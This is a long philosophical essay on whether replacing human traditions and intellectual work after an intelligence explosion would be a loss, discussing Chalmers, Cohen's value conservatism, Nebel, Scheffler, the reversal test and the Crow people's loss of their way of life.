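# Whether losing human traditions and intellectual pursuits after an intelligence explosion would be a loss

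## The question and the terms needed to answer it

*The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), considers what would be good and bad about a world in which machines had become far more intelligent than people. Some judgments are easy, such as that ending disease and poverty would be good and destroying all sentient life would be bad. Two of the harder ones concern how people would spend their lives once their survival was secure. If humans survive, Chalmers writes in section 5, the rapid replacement of their practices and traditions "would be regarded as subjectively bad by some but not by others". Living through such a change might also be bad in itself, perhaps because "certain intellectual endeavours would come to seem pointless". Chalmers leaves both matters open. Nobody knows what such a world would be like, and even if we did, it would be hard to judge how good it was.

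The question is clearest if people survive the intelligence explosion, stay healthy and have plenty of everything. The end of a festival or a branch of scholarship may then be the main thing left to regret, and the question is whether that regret is justified. If machines killed or impoverished people, such losses would be a small part of the disaster. In this report, a practice is a shared activity with its own skills and standards of success, such as chess, mathematics or a ritual. A tradition is a practice or belief that people keep partly because their predecessors handed it down.

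Chalmers's word "rapid" matters because traditions have always died out, but often slowly enough that few people had to live first by the old ways and then by the new. An intelligence explosion could replace traditions within a few years, while the people whose plans and friendships depended on them were still in mid-life. In a later reply to commentators, Chalmers doubted that this would be just a faster version of the familiar quarrel between old and young, because the difference in power would be much greater. The old usually have something to offer the young in return for some loyalty to their ways, and it is far from clear that people would have enough to offer superintelligent machines.

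### What an intelligence explosion is

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Chalmers explains why the process would repeat. If a machine is more intelligent than people, it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people could design. People designed the first machine, so its successor must be more intelligent than it is, and the successor can take the same step again. If every machine in the series does what it is capable of, the series reaches superintelligence, which Chalmers places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that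 human is above a mouse. The argument assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design intelligence, which is doubtful. If the gains shrink at every step, the series may level off early. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that capabilities in an explosion could grow faster than exponentially without heading towards infinity, and that truly runaway growth requires the time for each cycle of improvement to fall rapidly towards zero.

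By December 2026, AI systems do a good part of the work of building their successors. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Bauschard's *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026) lists the proof among several announcements from a single week. AI systems' judgement lags behind these abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had models design new tests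 for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

### Good for whom, and good for what

Chalmers uses "subjectively bad" as a technical phrase about agent-relative value, which he calls subjective value. Agent-relative value is how good or bad something is for a particular person and for those the person cares about. For example, a parent at a school sports day has a stake in their own child winning the race that the other children's parents do not share. Agent-neutral value, which Chalmers calls objective value, is how good or bad something is from no particular person's standpoint. For example, it is good when a stranger's toothache stops, whoever the stranger is, and people can see this without having any connection to the stranger.

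Something is "subjectively" bad, in this sense, if it is bad for a particular person, whether or not that person thinks so. Smoking, for example, can be bad for a smoker who thinks it harmless. So when Chalmers writes that some people would *regard* the replacement of traditions as subjectively bad, he leaves open whether it would *be* bad for them. Philosophers who think a person's good consists in getting what that person wants, on reflection, will see little difference between the two. Those who think people can be wrong about their own good, even after reflection, will see a large difference. On their view, someone might mourn a custom that had only done harm, or be indifferent to losing one whose disappearance had made their life poorer.

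Chalmers also does not say whether replacing traditions would be bad from a neutral standpoint. He says that the wholesale replacement of humans by machines would plausibly be bad subjectively, but that there is a case for calling it objectively good if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. Somebody could argue the same way about practices. If machines, or people with their help, developed music and mathematics richer than any that exist now, the world might contain more of value even though the people attached to the old music and mathematics were worse off.

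Another distinction is between instrumental and final value. Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it brings about. A bus ticket has this kind of value, so it is worth nothing once the bus service is free. Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake. An afternoon with an old friend may lift the spirits or lead to a job, but it would be worth having if it did neither. Most practices have both kinds of value. A historian's research produces knowledge that others use, and for many historians it is also a good way to spend a life.

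Machines that do the work better threaten the instrumental value most directly, since anyone who wants the result can get it from them. They may also threaten the final value, because some things seem to be worth doing for their own sake only as long as they are also useful. The volunteers of a lifeboat crew, for example, may value the discipline of the drill and the company of the others well beyond any rescue they make. If there were no more ships at sea, they could still launch the boat every Sunday, but many of them would feel that they were only pretending to prepare for a rescue. Answers to Chalmers's question divide on several main points, and one is whether human inquiry is more like the afternoon with the friend or the lifeboat drill.

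### Loss in one respect, loss on balance

People who argue about whether a change is a loss often make compatible claims, because they mean different things by "loss". A change is a loss in one respect if something valuable disappears, whatever replaces it. A change is a loss on balance if it leaves the world worse, counting all gains and losses. Someone who says that the end of a tradition would be a loss in one respect can still fully accept the case for curing disease.

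Grief can fit the first kind of loss even when the second kind is absent. Parents grieve when a child leaves home, though most of them would be dismayed if the child never left. Their grief is appropriate because the daily life of that household, which they valued, is over. It would be a mistake only if that life had never been worth having. People's grief for their traditions after an intelligence explosion would therefore be some evidence that those traditions had value, but very weak evidence that the explosion had made things worse.

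The same holds for dread, which, unlike grief, is about the future. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman (2026) describes fits of dread, roughly weekly since the release of ChatGPT, at the prospect that everyone may soon lose their job. Lederman also quotes Bill Gates asking what purpose humans would have if they had solved problems like hunger and disease. Gates grants that solving them would be a gain, but worries that a much better world might be worse in one respect. Not everyone shares this worry. The speaker in *human life in a post agi world talk*, on the economist Tyler Cowen's website, expects the stakes to be so high for the foreseeable future that people will suffer from too much meaning, "a kind of exhaustion".

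Weighing the losses against the gains means comparing unlike things, and there may be no exact rate at which cured diseases make up for abandoned rituals. This hardly matters for the largest gains, since few people would keep malaria to save a festival. A harder question is whether a society would have to choose between them. Chalmers remarks that superintelligent machines that shared human values could presumably bring about a situation that accorded with those values. If a society could have the cure and keep the festival, the value of the cure would not excuse losing the festival, even if the two changes together left the world better off. A loss that people could easily have avoided needs its own justification.

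### Four meanings of "pointless"

Chalmers's second worry is about intellectual work, and the word "pointless" covers at least four different complaints.

People often mean that nobody needs the product. If a ferryman keeps rowing after the town has built a bridge, all his passengers could have walked across instead. His rowing has lost the instrumental value the town used to pay for. But it still keeps him fit, and a well-judged crossing in a strong current is as fine as it was before.

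Others mean that nobody can have priority, which is being the first to discover or prove something. Scholars care about priority, and for some it is most of the motive. They would have little hope of it in a field where machines had already found every result within human reach. But a schoolchild who works out a proof of Pythagoras's theorem unaided still understands the theorem, even though others proved it more than two thousand years ago.

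More drastically, the standard of success may no longer make sense. Suppose a candidate keeps campaigning for a seat on a council that the government has abolished. The candidate can still make speeches, and supporters can mark ballots, but nothing would count as winning or losing the seat. This is worse than the position of the ferryman, who can still row well or badly.

Finally, an activity may merely feel futile. This feeling can accompany any of the other three conditions or occur without them. An exhausted nurse, for example, may feel that their work is futile even though lives depend on it. The other conditions can also occur without the feeling, as when a clerk enjoys compiling reports that nobody opens.

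A recent exchange shows how easily these are confused. In *Interview with Micah Zarin* (2026), published on his blog Azimuth, the mathematical physicist John Baez recalls being surprised by the interviewer's fear that AI would make a career in mathematics pointless. Baez suggested doing mathematics with the help of AI. That may help with a feeling of futility. It also answers the complaint that nobody needs a human mathematician's results, but only while a mathematician with an AI system does better than the system alone. Someone who wanted above all to be first would get a share of the credit at best.

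### Who could judge

People who agreed on these terms could still disagree about whether a particular change was a loss, and it is not obvious whose judgment should count. The candidates are the people who now take part in a practice, their descendants, outsiders, the people who build the machines, and the machines.

Present participants know the practice from the inside, and often its value can be seen only from there. They also have the most to lose, and they have not tried the alternative. Their descendants will have lived with the alternative, but perhaps without ever experiencing the practice. People tend to adjust their preferences to the options available, and philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. If the grandchildren of the last mathematicians were perfectly happy without mathematics, it might have mattered less than its admirers supposed, or the grandchildren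 might have no idea what they were missing. Their contentment alone would not show which explanation was right. Outsiders avoid both kinds of partiality, but they may fail to see any value in the practice.

The companies building AI have more influence over the outcome than any of these groups, but that does not give them the right to decide it. Some of them acknowledge this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that whether and how to go ahead with rapid self-improvement in AI must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". Informed choices are hard to make when the companies hold the information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help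 competitors.

Whether greater intelligence would make machines better judges of value depends on an old dispute, which Chalmers presents as one between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. In Hume's view, a being with any degree of intelligence and rationality could have any values, so superintelligence would confer no special authority about what is worth keeping. Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence and rationality go together, machines might come to see what matters better than people do. Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. Present systems do not yet test this, because they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's trials, Newsroom America reports.

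The right judge may also depend on the kind of value at issue. The people who perform a ritual have a stronger claim to be heard than any outsider, human or artificial, about what its end would mean for them, but not about whether the world as a whole would be better or worse.

### Why these cases

No one has lived through an intelligence explosion, so the evidence has to come from cases that resemble one in some respect. The case of an Oxford college involves no machines, so it is useful for asking whether people have reason to keep a valuable thing when they could replace it with something better. The Crow people of the North American plains lost the way of life on which their standards of success depended. Their history helps explain one meaning of "pointless", but because the loss came under duress and in poverty, it is a poor guide to a world of plenty. When a language is endangered,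 its speakers, their children and outside linguists can each claim the right to judge the loss.

Go and chess are rare cases in which we can see what people did after machines overtook every human player. Philosophy and mathematics are a harder test because, unlike games, they produce something people need. The proposal to leave discovery to better minds is still mostly theoretical in philosophy, but mathematicians in 2026 already have to decide how to respond to it, while companies control the strongest systems. The last case is an imaginary world in which no human effort serves any practical purpose, so people would need a reason other than usefulness to do anything.

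## An Oxford college and the case for keeping what already has value

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen spent the last part of his career at All Souls, an Oxford college that has no undergraduates. He firmly opposed the British Conservative Party, but a proposal that All Souls accept outside funding prompted him to defend a different kind of conservatism. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he describes and begins to defend a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. Philosophers now call this view value conservatism.

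Cohen agreed to replace All Souls with a fictional college in the paper, because critics might have mocked the argument as the parochial concern of a member of an elite institution. Michael Otsuka, who edited a posthumous collection of Cohen's writings, explains in the *Editor's Preface* (2012) that he restored the references to All Souls, and that this preserved something of value that might otherwise have been lost. The critics would have had a point about motive, since a fellow of a comfortable college has obvious reasons to want it left alone. But the comfort also makes All Souls a useful case, because nobody would have gone hungry whatever the college decided.

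### Cohen's three grounds

Cohen gives most attention to what he calls particular value. A person can value something as the particular valuable thing it is, and not only for the amount of value in it. Suppose a sculptor can make a slightly better statue only by breaking up a fine one for its marble. If the owner happily agrees, Cohen argues, the owner treats the old statue as if it had "the merely instrumental value of being a vessel of aesthetic value". An owner who would give up the statue for any gain in beauty keeps it only as a means to having as much beauty as possible. But a fine statue is valuable for its own sake, so the owner is wrong about the kind of value it has, even if not about the amount. Someone who valued it properly would have some reason to regret its destruction, whatever replaced it.

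The philosopher Jacob Nebel quotes this charge in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021). He agrees that we should care about valuable things and not just the value in them, but he doubts that this gives us a reason to keep them. Suppose you own a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, and you lose it in acquiring another of hers that you value just as much and for the same reason. It is not obvious that you have anything to regret, even though you never thought of either dress as a mere means. Cohen therefore needs a further reason for favouring things that already exist.

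Cohen's idea is most persuasive when the valuable thing is a person. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, remarks that the new children do not make the outcome better in the respect that matters most to a parent. But much of the example's force comes from a parent's love, which Cohen treats separately, as personal value. People value some things because of a special relation to them, as Cohen valued a favourite pencil eraser that he did not think especially valuable in itself. Personal value is agent-relative, so a fellow who has dined in the same hall for thirty years may have a reason to keep it as it is that a visitor does not share.

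Cohen's remaining ground, which he discusses more briefly, is that people must accept some things as given. He called an "attitude of universal mastery over everything" repugnant and, at the limit, insane. This ground would matter more after an intelligence explosion, when people might be able to change almost anything they disliked. But it needs a rule for deciding what to accept, since short sight is also given and nobody objects to correcting it. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, suggests a modest version. People who are always looking for improvements may be less happy than people who enjoy what they have, even if they usually find them. Someone who kept comparing their spouse with possible replacements would have a worse marriage, whatever they concluded. On this reading, accepting the given means leaving much of one's life out of such comparisons.

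None of the three grounds is absolute. Cohen allowed that a large enough gain can justify replacing a valuable thing. He called conservatism an expensive taste because conservatives give up some value to keep the things that have it.

### Whether the old thing is really worth less

Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, so they would replace the statue if doing so made the world better. Many would reply to Cohen that it would not. Sass sets out this reply in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*. A thing's history can add to its final value, so the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation is worth more than an identical pen from the same box. The customs of All Souls may have this kind of value, and they are also useful if they keep up the members' morale. A consequentialist can weigh all this against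 the benefits of a proposed reform and conclude, without any bias towards existing things, that the college should leave its customs alone.

The reply would give old traditions some protection even against superintelligent machines. A machine might design a more beautiful ceremony than any college has, but it could not make that ceremony five hundred years old, although the new ceremony would eventually acquire a history too.

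Cohen's defenders can stipulate that the replacement is slightly better even after counting the old building's history. If people still feel that they should keep the old building, their judgment seems to support Cohen. Consequentialists can answer that these people have not really accepted the stipulation and still think the old building is more valuable. O'Brien's *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) also concludes that our judgments about Cohen's own cases do not favour his view over more standard theories of value.

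O'Brien offers a purer case. In one possible history, a valuable thing has always existed and then ceases to exist. In another, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. Past and future are both endless, so the thing lasts equally long in each history, but only the first includes its destruction. Cohen's view can explain why someone would prefer the second history, which many rival views cannot. Quigley doubts that the case gives Cohen's view much support. Cohen thought that every sane person was a conservative to some degree, but someone indifferent between these two histories would hardly seem insane.

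Sass defends conservatism by distinguishing reasons to preserve a thing from reasons to create it. Suppose a town must choose between keeping its cathedral and clearing the site for a theme park that would bring jobs and give the children something to do. Many people would keep the cathedral. If the site were empty, the same people might build the theme park, even if they knew that a new cathedral would one day matter as much to the town as the old one does now. In Sass's numerical example, the reason to preserve one thing has a weight of 98 and the reason to create it a weight of 90, while for a rival both weights are 95. If neither exists, we should create the rival, because 95 is more than 90, but if the first thing already exists, we should keep it, because 98 is more than 95. If a thing's value corresponds to the strength of the reason to create it, we should in that case keep the less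 valuable thing.

If existence itself adds value, as a consequentialist could say, it is puzzling why it adds nothing to a theme park or a pleasant afternoon. Sass's explanation is that the cathedral connects the town with its past, and that people owe this heritage a kind of respect. Pulling down a war memorial to make room for a theme park would insult the dead in a way that never building the memorial would not. This explanation suits traditions well, but it gives no reason to protect valuable practices that are only a few years old.

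### Scheffler and Nebel on where the reason comes from

Cohen thinks the reason to preserve a thing comes mainly from the thing itself, while the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that it comes from our valuing the thing. A person who dislikes opera can recognise that an opera house is valuable without personally valuing it, and so might feel little if it closed. Valuing something means, in part, seeing oneself as having reasons to respond to it in certain ways, such as cherishing and protecting it. Scheffler holds that if the thing is worth valuing, the person really does have these reasons, even when something as good or better could replace it. His view also explains why the bias favours what exists, since valuing involves attachment, which requires acquaintance, and nobody can be acquainted with a thing that does not yet exist. The fellows of All Souls cannot yet love a reformed college,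 though they might come to love it just as much as the present one.

Nebel thinks this account leaves out too much. People seem to have some reason to preserve a remote wilderness that nobody has ever visited, or a great work of art that nobody appreciates. They also have reason to protect what other people value. Scheffler could explain this by saying that the loss would harm those people, but Nebel imagines a case in which the owner of something valued would grow to love its replacement and end up very slightly better off. Even then, it seems that a bystander who could easily save the original should do so.

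Nebel's own proposal begins with what he calls status-value, the value something has if it is worth caring about for its own sake. People are the clearest example. We want things to go well for whatever we care about in this way, and being destroyed is usually bad for it, so we have a reason to preserve it. We have no matching reason to create a replacement. Many philosophers think that existing cannot be better for someone than never existing, because if the person had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. Nebel extends this point to anything that can fare well or badly. His proposal therefore explains why we have more reason to keep what exists than to replace it, which Cohen's argument did not explain.

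A limitation of Nebel's view is that it covers only things that can fare well or badly. People and animals plainly can. Nebel is inclined to include ecosystems, sculptures and friendships, since bulldozing an ecosystem seems bad for the ecosystem, but he does not insist on this. If someone thinks a sculpture can be damaged but not harmed, the view gives them no reason to preserve it for its own sake.

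### Sandcastles, pleasures, a lost book and a changed college

Nebel tests the three views on some awkward cases. A good sandcastle has some value of its own, so Cohen's principle, taken literally, gives us a reason to protect it from the tide for ever. But we seem to have no such reason, even if we could protect it. Cohen's answer for bonfires and shooting stars was that it is in their nature to disappear. Nebel replies that someone who lets the sandcastle go because permanence would spoil it seems to care more about its value than about the sandcastle itself, which is the attitude Cohen condemns. Scheffler can say that we value sandcastles partly because they do not last. Nebel can say that it would be bad for a sandcastle if somebody kicked it over half-built, but not if it lasted only as long as its builder intended.

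Pleasure raises a different difficulty for Cohen's principle. If you could exchange a pleasant sensation for a slightly more pleasant one, you would have no reason to keep the one you have. The principle implies that you would, because the sensation exists and is good for its own sake. On Nebel's view, a pleasure is good for the person who feels it but is not itself something to care for. Scheffler can say that we are not attached to particular sensations, though we may be attached to kinds of pleasure. If people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure and gained a greater capacity for intellectual pleasure, they might be happier overall and still have something to regret. Many changes after an intelligence explosion might similarly replace old kinds of enjoyment with new ones.

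The second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* has been lost since antiquity. Suppose scholars found a fake written by Averroes, the medieval commentator on Aristotle, and could recover the original only by destroying the fake. Nebel thinks they would have reason to do so. Cohen's principle can't explain why, because it protects only things that exist, which include the fake but not the original. Scheffler's account has trouble too, since nobody alive has ever been acquainted with the lost book. If merely admiring the thought of it gives scholars a reason to restore it, then admiring the thought of a future masterpiece should give them an equally good reason to create it, and the bias towards what exists disappears.

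Nebel then imagines that All Souls takes outside money, admits undergraduates, hosts kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label. The fellows discover the next day that they can reverse everything. Cohen would surely have wanted them to, but under his principle they have some reason to preserve the record label and none to bring back the college. Quigley notes that Cohen accepted this implication and regarded it as a shortcoming. Nebel thinks the original college is more worth caring about than its successor. Quigley objects that this makes the case too easy, because a consequentialist would also restore the better college. The case tests conservatism only if the new college is at least as good as the old one.

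With that correction, Quigley argues, only a view based on attachment gives the right answer. The fellows who remember the old college have a strong reason to restore it straight away. That reason weakens as they get used to the new one, and may be gone once nobody remembers anything else. Quigley replaces Scheffler's "acquaintance" with familiarity, which comes in degrees and can outlast its object. The drawback is that people can also be familiar with things that have never existed. Someone who has spent years designing a dream house would rather have that house than a slightly better one designed by a stranger. Quigley accepts this, and concludes that the conservative attitude is fundamentally a form of attachment, which happens to be mostly to existing things.

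### Whether these views protect traditions

A tradition exists only while people carry it on, and they change it as they do, so it is less obvious what it means to preserve a tradition than to preserve a statue. Nebel reads Cohen's principle broadly enough to include practices, traditions and whole cultures, such as that of the Byzantine Empire. On this reading, the end of any valuable tradition would be bad from a neutral standpoint as well as for the people attached to it, and even people outside the tradition would have some reason to regret it.

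In a review of Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* (2013), Bader points out that Cohen's bias extends beyond what exists now to anything that will exist whatever we choose. If a new practice is certain to replace an old one, the bias favours both equally, so particular value gives nobody a reason to regret the replacement. If an intelligence explosion that ended human traditions could not be stopped or steered, Cohen's main argument might therefore give little reason to regret their loss.

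Scheffler's view does not have this consequence, because people are attached to the traditions they have and not yet to future ones. On his view, people have reason to preserve a tradition for as long as they value it and are right to do so. That reason belongs primarily to the participants, which fits Chalmers's remark that some people would regard the change as bad for them and others would not. The view also has a troubling implication for traditions that have lost most of their followers. The speakers of a dying language have a strong reason to keep it going, but if their children never learn to value it, that reason disappears when the last speakers die.

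Whether Nebel's view covers traditions depends on whether anything can be good or bad for a tradition. He mentions with approval the idea that something can be good for a purposeful activity if it helps achieve the activity's purpose. On that account, a lack of recruits is bad for a choir. But Nebel also says that we have no reason to prolong a conversation beyond its proper end, and some traditions may have a proper end. A society founded to campaign for a reform has no obvious interest in continuing once the reform is law. A tradition must also be worth caring about. Things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, as Nebel observes, but nobody has reason to want them to go well. People who think that only sentient beings can fare well or badly will have to protect traditions for the sake of those who take part in them.

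On all three views, the case for a tradition is strongest when keeping it means giving up something new. The sculptor had to break up one statue to make the other. A machine can prove theorems or compose music without destroying anything, and people who prefer the old practice can carry on with it. If the practice ends, it will probably be because they gradually stop, and value conservatism would then mainly be a reason for them to continue.

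### The reversal test

People often prefer what they already have for no good reason, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. Value conservatism may be nothing more than this. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord describe a survey that offered California electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. One group of customers had a reliable supply, and the other had a cheaper, less reliable one. In the first group, 60.2% chose to keep their service and 5.7% chose the other group's. In the second, 58.3% chose to keep theirs and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. It is unlikely that so many customers in both groups happened to have the service that suited them best.

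Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. When people think that changing some quantity in one direction would make things worse, we should ask them about changing it in the other. If they think that would be worse too, they are claiming that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Only a few of the possible levels can be like that, so they need to explain why the present one is among them. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to human intelligence. Many people who think it would be bad to raise everyone's intelligence also think it would be bad to lower it, and Bostrom and Ord find their explanations unconvincing. A fellow of All Souls who thought the college would be worse with either more ceremony or less would need to give the same kind of explanation.

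People can sometimes meet Bostrom and Ord's challenge to justify keeping things as they are. They can argue that evolution has found the best level, that making the change would be burdensome, that it would be too risky, or that there is no reason to turn existing people into very different ones. A defender of old customs might adapt the point about evolution and say that generations of trial and error have fitted the customs to human life. Bostrom and Ord reply that biological traits suited to an old environment may not suit a new one, and an intelligence explosion would change the environment greatly.

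To deal with the costs of change, they add a second thought experiment. A poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly makes up for it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Nobody would pour in more poison to keep intelligence where it was. If the rise is welcome when it happens by itself, bringing it about deliberately should have been good in the first place.

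The test applies less neatly to traditions than to intelligence, because exchanging one ceremony for another is not a move up or down a scale. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than its inventors recognise. Bostrom and Ord say that it is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to include a peak in value. The test is therefore weakest for the kind of change an intelligence explosion would bring.

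In the 2015 paper, Nebel replies that a preference for the status quo can be rational, but only if the status quo contains something valuable. If a genie offered to make British drivers keep to the right, with no cost, confusion or accidents, the fact that they now drive on the left would be no reason to refuse. But when the status quo does contain something valuable, and if value conservatism is true, a change in either direction may destroy something that people have reason to keep. Either raising or lowering human intelligence might damage existing ways of life. Opponents of both changes can therefore give the explanation that the test requires, though the benefits of greater intelligence may still outweigh their reason for opposing it.

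Cohen argued that Bostrom and Ord's test does not apply to his view, because they discuss only how good the consequences of a change would be, whereas his claim was about how to treat valuable things. Nebel thinks this argument fails, because a world in which people treat valuable things as they should may be better for that reason.

Nebel's reply depends on value conservatism being true, and he does not claim to offer a new argument for it. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* argues that the view is simply status quo bias in the form of a theory. This is a serious objection to Cohen's method. If people habitually overvalue what they already have, they will feel that the fine statue should stay whether or not Cohen is right, so the feeling is poor evidence for his view. The same doubt applies to the old cathedral. It applies less to O'Brien's two histories, since neither is the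 status quo, although an ordinary dislike of losses could also explain a preference between them. The objection is weaker against views based on attachment. Bostrom and Ord concede that there may be nothing irrational in growing fond of a mug, and people's attachments, and the pain of breaking them, are real whatever caused the attachments.

### Many small changes or one large one

If people do have some reason to keep what already has value, the next question is how strong that reason is. Bader treats Cohen's bias as a threshold, so that a replacement must be better than the original by more than a certain amount. Quigley suggests a multiplier, so that a moderate conservative might count a familiar thing at 1.2 times its real value. Either way, whether a change is justified can depend on how it is divided up.

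Suppose, purely for illustration, that a practice is worth 100 and that its owner, perhaps a college or a whole community, will replace it only for a gain of more than 10. The owner refuses a version that is 5% better, because the gain is only 5, and will refuse the same offer every year. Each later version builds on the one before, so the owner never reaches any of them. But the owner would immediately accept a single replacement worth 307, because the gain is 207. Since 23 successive improvements of 5% would have produced about the same value (1.05^23 ≈ 3.07), the owner accepts all at once a change that it would refuse to make gradually.

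Fewer than 23 steps are needed. Two improvements of 5% offered together give a gain of 10.25, which is just enough, so anyone who wanted the owner to give up the practice would only have to combine the offers.

The order of the offers can matter as well. Bader describes a case that we can illustrate with similar numbers. The owner of a practice worth 100 could replace it with one worth 108 or one worth 115, and again requires a gain of more than 10 at each change. The owner should refuse the practice worth 108 and accept the one worth 115. But an owner who takes the one worth 108 by mistake should then keep it, because switching to the one worth 115 would now gain only 7. Similarly, people might have good reason to resist a new way of life, and their grandchildren might have equally good reason to resist going back. Nebel argues that preferences can rationally depend on the starting point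 in this way. If that is right, the grandparents' objections are no better a guide to whether the change was an improvement than the grandchildren's contentment is.

A conservative can answer that the illustration counts the small steps wrongly, because a tradition can change a little and still be the same tradition. If a college alters one custom a year for 23 years, its members may never have replaced anything, and at each stage they can keep what they care about most. They need a gain of more than 10 only for a real replacement, so they can accept every small step. They reach 307 in either case, but only the sudden change breaks the connection with what they had. Gradual change does not guarantee that connection, since enough small reforms could also turn All Souls into a record label, but it gives the members time to notice and turn back.

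The speed of an intelligence explosion therefore matters in two ways. A modest bias toward existing traditions protects them against slight improvements, but machines might make possible improvements large enough to outweigh any such bias. These improvements might also arrive all at once, so that traditions that could have been reformed are replaced instead. If little would be lost by waiting, a community that valued its traditions would have reason to adopt even a very large improvement slowly, while fully intending to accept it in the end.

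## The Crow after the buffalo and practices that stop making sense

The fellows of All Souls would still have known what counted as good scholarship or a good dinner, whatever outside money did to the college. But the Crow (Apsáalooke), a people of the northern plains, lost their way of life so completely that one woman said she no longer understood the life she was living. They had hunted buffalo in what is now southeastern Montana and northern Wyoming, and fought the Sioux, the Cheyenne, the Blackfeet and other neighbours for hunting grounds. Then white settlers destroyed the herds. By the mid-1880s the US government had confined the Crow to a reservation and outlawed war between tribes.

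Plenty Coups, a chief who lived from 1848 to 1932, had been a warrior before the change and led his people through it. In old age he told his life story to Frank Linderman, a white writer, but refused to talk about anything that happened after the buffalo disappeared. When the buffalo went away, he said, the hearts of his people fell to the ground. "After this nothing happened." In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear starts from that last sentence and asks how people should face the possibility that their own culture will collapse.

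### Counting coups

A warrior counted coups by performing acts of daring against an enemy, which earned him the right to sit with the men and recount them. TIME's *Books*, a review of Linderman's biography, quotes his list of qualifying acts. A warrior could strike an armed enemy with a stick, a whip or a bow before otherwise harming him, take a living enemy's weapons, or steal a horse tied to a lodge in the enemy's camp. He could also plant a coup-stick in the ground in front of the enemy, but he then had to hold that line or die, as the philosopher Charles Taylor explains in The New York Review of Books (2007).

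The Crow honoured a man for tapping an armed enemy with a stick when he could have shot him. Lear explains this by the needs of nomadic hunters, who had no fixed borders and had to make their rivals acknowledge a boundary that moved as they did. The tap made an enemy recognise that he was on Crow ground before anything worse happened to him, which he could not have done if he had been killed outright.

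Crow boys began preparing for war early. *When the buffalo went away* (2026), a post on vishalblog, retells a story from Plenty Coups's childhood in which his grandfather taught him to run by sending him after a yellow butterfly. When he caught it, his grandfather told him to rub its wings over his heart and ask for its grace and swiftness, and soon all the boys were doing the same. War shaped the lives of women and girls too. The anthropologist Robert Lowie, whom both Lear and Taylor quote, found that girls as well as boys took their names from a famous man's exploits, and that wives drew honour from their husbands' deeds. Even the Sun Dance, a major religious ceremony, was a prayer for revenge.

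On the reservation a man could still push a stick into the ground, but he had no enemy to face and no hunting territory to defend. Taking a horse from a neighbouring tribe was now theft and a matter for the police. In the old days a warrior who planted his stick and ran away had failed, but on the reservation a man could not fail in this way because nothing he did would count as an attempt.

The Crow warrior was in much the same position as the candidate for a seat on an abolished council. But the candidate could get on with the rest of life, whereas most of the rest of Crow life had also depended on hunting and war.

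### "After this nothing happened"

The remark is literally false, since Plenty Coups testified before Congress several times, urged young Crow men to enlist in the First World War, and represented American Indians at the burial of the Unknown Soldier. Lear asks how it could still be true. He sets aside the reading that Plenty Coups meant only that he and his people were miserable, because it treats a statement about the world as a symptom. He argues that events matter to people only within a framework of shared purposes, which determines what counts as a victory, a disgrace or a step towards adulthood. The Crow lost that framework, and with it the concepts they needed to tell a story about what came next.

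Lear illustrates this with a customer who orders her usual buffalo burger. The waiter tells her that she can't have one, because she ate the last buffalo a week ago. She can still place an order, even though the restaurant can't fill it. In a second version, restaurants have died out, so nothing anyone says could be an order. Lear thinks the Crow were in this second position, and he calls their loss "the real loss of a point of view".

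Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman who also spoke to Linderman, described what this was like in a family. Her people had never struck children. But when a granddaughter ran off to a dance with a bad young man, Pretty Shield brought her home and beat her with a saddle strap, because there seemed to be nothing else to do. She was ashamed of it, and said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." The boys who chased butterflies had done as their elders suggested because they wanted to become the men their elders admired. vishalblog suggests that Pretty Shield could no longer persuade her grandchildren because they shared no such aim with her.

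This is a lot to build on one remark, and the rest of the remark gives some support to a simpler reading. Plenty Coups added that there was little singing anywhere, and that Linderman had seen that part of his life and knew it as well as he did. He may have been an old man who disliked talking about a sad time to someone who had been there. His exact words are also uncertain. David Toole points out in *Negotiating Evidence* that Plenty Coups spoke through a translator, and *Hearing Native Voices*, a Montana Office of Public Instruction lesson plan on Crow and Sioux speeches, warns that translators sometimes edited or summarised what speakers said.

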